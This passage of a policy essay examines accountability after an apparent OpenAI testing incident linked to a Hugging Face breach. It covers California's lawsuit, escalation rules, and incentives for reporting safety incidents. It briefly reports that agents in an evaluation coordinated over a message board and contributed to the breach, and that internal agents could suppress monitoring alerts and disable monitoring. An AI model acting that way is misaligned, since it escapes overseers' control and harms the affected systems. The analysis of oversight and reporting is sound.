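According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the June alert did not stop the evaluation either. As with Microsoft's old key, somebody in the company had important information, but nobody with enough authority acted on it. The team in May needed a rule about whom to tell and what that person then had to do. A whistleblower law would probably not have helped, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the team was afraid to speak.

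OpenAI has since written such rules. They specify when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In late August the company also had its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. The hold is better evidence of changed priorities than a staff training course would be, because delay is very expensive for a frontier developer.

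No independent body has published an examination of the managers' decisions. Wijk and colleagues spent six unpaid days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies, and the company could remove non-public information from their report, though they describe any important redactions. OpenAI (2026) had its own Safety and Security Committee oversee its internal review. The Decoder reports that METR has called for deeper independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated Microsoft in this way, but no comparable body has done so for AI.

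#### California's allegations

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, and no court has yet ruled on his claims. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and deceived the public about its safety and security. He calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the community, and wants a judge to order changes and make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to. He also argues that the Hugging Face hack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

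OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson told Boone that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and deal with the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports, and would keep working with the Attorney General.

OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals, which concedes part of the factual case but does not establish that it broke the law. The company can argue that the incident was not foreseeable because the agents combined flaws nobody had known about. Bonta has a good answer to this, that OpenAI could have expected models being tested on finding flaws to find some, even without predicting the exact flaw. The deception claim is harder to judge from outside because it depends on what OpenAI had promised and what its managers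 knew at the time.

A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than a fine. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company of that size, but the order would affect its work every day. A judge would still have to decide what the order should require and find somebody competent to check compliance.

### Does blame make people hide problems?

Critics of legal accountability argue that it makes people keep quiet. In the 1990s, the psychologist Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in hosp, ital units and found that those with better leadership and teamwork had *more* recorded errors, apparently because their nurses were not afraid to report them. Punishment for high error counts would therefore have fallen on the units most willing to report.

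The California lawsuit gives AI companies a reason to worry that their own findings could be used against them. Boone notes that Bonta refers to OpenAI's report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and to its published research on how hard capable models are to supervise. Lawyers at other developers may conclude that it is safer not to write such findings down. Microsoft showed similar caution when the Cyber Safety Review Board asked about correcting the mistaken explanation on its website. The company replied that describing its deliberations would disclose legally privileged information.

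Yet Microsoft left that explanation uncorrected for months when it faced no penalty for doing so, and corrected it only after the board had asked repeatedly. Silence is often convenient even without a threat of punishment. There is also some evidence that consequences improve security. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) compared American states before and after they adopted laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches. The laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. The effect is modest and comes from conventional cybersecurity, but it is better evidence than most of what companies say about their cultures, because the researchers could compare states that adopted the laws at different times.

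This is consistent with the meta-analysis's finding that punishment has little connection with employees' compliance. An engineer who shares a password is usually in a hurry and not thinking about penalties, whereas directors weigh costs when they set a budget. Punishing the engineer may therefore do little except discourage people from reporting problems, while a cost imposed on the company could change what the directors are willing to pay for.

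Aviation has a practical compromise. American pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days to a confidential scheme run by NASA, but the scheme does not protect them if they committed a crime or caused an accident. A similar rule for AI could protect the person who reports a runaway test while leaving the company liable if its managers heard the warning and let the test continue.

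The company also needs a reason to pass the report on to the authorities. Suppose a company discovers a dangerous lapse and expects a €2 million penalty if it tells them. If it stays silent, the lapse has a 20% chance of being discovered. Hiding it is then cheaper on average if the penalty for concealment is below €10 million, since 20% of €10 million is €2 million. Legislators could encourage reporting by raising the penalty for concealment, lowering the penalty for lapses that companies report, or making discovery more likely through whistleblower protection and more frequent inspections.

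SB 53 gives developers the wrong incentive on reporting critical safety incidents. A developer that fails to report one risks only the law's small penalty, while reporting it might lead to a much more expensive lawsuit under California's older laws. If California wins against OpenAI, the judge could reduce this problem by giving the company credit for prompt disclosures while still ordering it to fix what it disclosed.
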